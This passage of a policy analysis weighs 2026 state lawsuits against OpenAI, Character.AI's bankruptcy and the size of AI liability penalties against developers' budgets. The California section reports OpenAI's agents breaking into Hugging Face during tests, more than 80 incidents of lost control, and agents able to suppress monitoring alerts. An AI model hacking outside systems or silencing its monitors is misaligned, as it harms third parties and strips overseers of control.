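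Eight more states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of them have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Oregon sued on 17 November, claiming $2.035 billion (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Including California, at least eleven states have sued, as has British Columbia.

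The main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. This is a shrewd choice because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public can concentrate on what the company promised and what it knew, whereas a bereaved family has to prove that ChatGPT contributed to a death with many possible causes. But the state may have to prove that specific statements were misleading, and OpenAI will presumably argue that general assurances about safety were not promises that nothing would go wrong.

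Relying on consumer law also protects the suits from some federal pressure. A December 2025 executive order directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that it does not address liability for harm under state product liability law. A general law against deceiving customers is an even less likely target. The administration would also find it awkward to oppose the suits in principle, because it prefers existing liability law.

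### California's claim over the Hugging Face attack

Most of these suits concern what ChatGPT tells its users, but the one that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November deals more with how OpenAI develops its models. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by building and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and it centres on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A month earlier, Iowa had included a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

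California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27.

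The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, or $5,000 per violation if both are responsible. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. At $5,000 each, 80 incidents would produce a penalty of $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a hypothetical million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion, though a judge would be very unlikely to award that much. It would take 200 violations at $5,000 each to equal SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, which is $1 million.

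California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, though these may be hard to calculate for a test that went wrong. The court order California is seeking could matter more. OpenAI's 2024 research budget was about $5 billion, so at that rate, halting all research for a month would waste more than $400 million. A judge would probably order something much narrower, such as better isolation for tests of hacking ability, which OpenAI says it is already working on.

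In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Using this argument as a legal defence could hurt OpenAI's case, because a company can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen a problem the whole industry had identified, though the complaint about being singled out may be fair.

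### The sums compared

The next table compares the known sums with the cost of two training runs and a year of research. The $100 million run is the smallest that SB 1047 would have covered, and roughly what 10^26 operations cost in 2024. The $1 billion run is an illustration. The $5 billion is an estimate, cited by Trout, of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024. Developers have grown since then, so the shares in the last column are probably too high for 2026.

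| Sum | Share of a $100m run | Share of a $1bn run | Share of $5bn yearly research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum for one violation: $1m | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| New York's or Illinois's maximum for a later violation: $3m | 3% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| SB 1047's cap for a first violation | 10% | 10% | 0.2% for the smaller run, 2% for the larger |
| SB 1047's cap for a later violation | 30% | 30% | 0.6% for the smaller run, 6% for the larger |
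| OpenAI's reported insurance cover: up to $300m | 300% | 30% | 6% |
| Oregon's claim: $2.035bn | 2,035% | 204% | 41% |
| Google and Character.AI's settlement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

SB 53's maximum penalty equals less than two hours of OpenAI's 2024 research spending. SB 1047's cap was much larger, but a developer that estimated a 5 percent chance of owing the full amount on a $1 billion model would have expected to pay at most $5 million for a first violation, excluding any damages. That is 0.1 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research spending.

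Oregon's claim is much larger, though the amount a plaintiff first asks for is a poor guide to what a court will award. If Oregon recovered 5 percent of its claim, OpenAI would pay about $102 million. That is about a hundred times SB 53's maximum penalty, and it would come from a single state's claim that does not rest on an AI liability statute.

The table uses the cost of a training run as its comparison, to show whether a cost is large enough to change a decision about a particular model. Cloud companies' capital spending would be a misleading comparison because Amazon, Microsoft and others build data centres that last for years and do much besides train models. Ramakrishnan's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars combines developers with their cloud partners, and any fine looks trivial beside it.

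#### What other litigation has cost

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, equal to 30 percent of the research budget in the table, shows that a lawsuit can be expensive for a frontier developer. But the case concerned how the company obtained books, so the settlement is little help in estimating what an injury claim would cost. American copyright law also lets courts award damages for each work without proof of what the owner lost, whereas an injured person normally has to prove both the loss and its cause.

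State consumer suits fall between the two. Like copyright claims, they can multiply a modest sum by a very large number. Meta's August 2026 settlement of child-safety claims over social media suggests how much they can yield, although accounts of the amount differ. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* says the states' approach won $942 million from Meta, while Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, gives $18 billion. The figures may not measure the same thing, but even the lower one is more than three times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. However, the litigation against Meta took years, and 42 attorneys general joined it in 2023.

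### Did lawsuits sink Character.AI?

Character.AI is the best candidate for a company destroyed by liability. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

The accounts point to a simpler explanation for Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, which is that revenue did not cover the computing bill. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026. Its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. Even if it had earned that much in all eight months, the $42.4 million would not have paid for computing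 alone. The monthly gap was wider in 2024, when computing cost $13.8 million a month.

Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also reports that the company blamed its failure on high development costs. Legal trouble may still have hastened the bankruptcy. A court filing listed "potential litigation related liabilities" among the causes, and lawsuits probably made it harder to find new investors. Before it settled, the company had also barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which must have driven away some of its most devoted users.

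By then Character.AI was no longer much of a frontier developer, having switched to adapting other developers' open models to save money. Its bankruptcy better illustrates Shavell's point about defendants who cannot pay. The company has more than $50 million of debt, and Disney has offered $20 million. If it raised nothing else and all its creditors shared equally, they would receive at most 40 cents on the dollar, before the costs of the bankruptcy. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not explain how the court will treat the lawsuits. Families who also have a claim against Google are in a much better position.

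### What developers changed

Several safety changes followed lawsuits, including Character.AI's limits on minors. OpenAI also took steps after parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their 16-year-old's suicide. A month later, Bonta was "encouraged" by what the company had done since the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026, but eight states sued the company two months later.

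The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but the companies also faced bad publicity and questions from regulators, and they might have made the same changes just to protect their reputations. The changes affected who may use a chatbot and how it talks to them, but did not obviously delay the training of a more capable model.

Voluntary changes are also easy to undo. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI was not required to keep its limits on minors and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer might have had to keep the limits if a court had ordered them.

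After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised changes that would affect frontier development more directly: more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. But it reported these plans on 26 August, before California announced its investigation. The company also had plenty of reason to act without a lawsuit, since its agents had compromised parts of its own research systems. Fear of liability may have added to the pressure, and at some point more than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

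California's complaint may also discourage labs from publishing safety research. Boone reports that it cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and the company's research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. As Ramakrishnan feared, a lawyer at another lab could point to the complaint and advise against publishing such research. That advice would be less persuasive if courts punished companies more heavily for concealing risks than for disclosing them, and the complaint does accuse OpenAI of disclosing too little.

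#### Releases, investors and lobbying

No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that it delayed or withheld a model because of one of these measures. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but cited the model's hacking ability. A company might not admit that it was afraid of being sued, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that none did. Still, developers readily complain about other rules, and a delay they could blame on a liability law would have helped their lobbyists.

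There is better evidence that developers take large legal costs seriously, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported interest in captive insurers. But that interest seems to come more from copyright cases and the shortage of commercial insurance than from any new statute.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which suggests that neither expects its penalties to cost much. OpenAI had earlier supported SB 3444, though it later disowned that bill's liability shield. Its early support hints that it worried more about open-ended claims under ordinary tort law than about capped penalties.

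#### The November fall in technology shares

Technology shares fell sharply on Thursday 5 November 2026 after the Democrats' election victory, as investors seemed to price in liability. European and Asian markets continued to fall on Friday.

A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne attributes the fall to concern that the new Congress would slow AI development and to fear that data centres would not earn an adequate return on their enormous cost. The second reason is unrelated to liability, and the first is only partly about it, because the Democrats had other plans for AI too. Later on Friday, futures pointed to a modest recovery for the Nasdaq. The fall shows that investors think Washington can affect the industry's profits, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of a liability law.

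### Threatened laws and a single enormous claim

Supporters of liability could reply that sums already paid are the wrong measure. A developer will sell a model for years, so it should consider future laws and accidents when deciding how to build it. A single catastrophe could cost more than every settlement so far.

The arithmetic supports part of this reply. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster, and a 20 percent chance of having to pay if it does. Its expected cost under negligence law is $40 million a year, or forty times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. If strict liability raised the chance of paying to 80 percent, the expected cost would be $160 million a year. The extra $120 million is 2.4 percent of the $5 billion research budget, which is enough to justify a serious safety programme.

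These probabilities are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on them. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, strict liability would add only $1.2 million. Developers who think a catastrophe is that unlikely will spend little to avoid liability for one, whatever the rule. Those with few assets have another reason to ignore the rule. At the original 1 percent risk, a developer that could pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt would expect the change in the law to cost it $6 million a year, although the expected harm to others would be just as large.

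A law that has only been proposed costs even less, because the developer can discount it by the chance that it never passes. If strict liability would add $120 million a year and has a 10 percent chance of becoming law, a risk-neutral company would count the threat as a cost of $12 million a year. Most of the proposals would not have applied to past accidents, so a developer could wait and adapt once a law passed. The AI LEAD Act would have applied to lawsuits filed after it passed, even over earlier harm, so the threat would have been relevant to models already in use.

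The point about claims for catastrophic harm is therefore the stronger half of the reply, but most of its force comes from negligence law, which already applied to AI developers before 2022. SB 53 and its successors do not change such claims, except that a victim's lawyer could quote the published safety plans. Strict liability would have made these claims much stronger and the Illinois shield would have made them much weaker, but neither passed.
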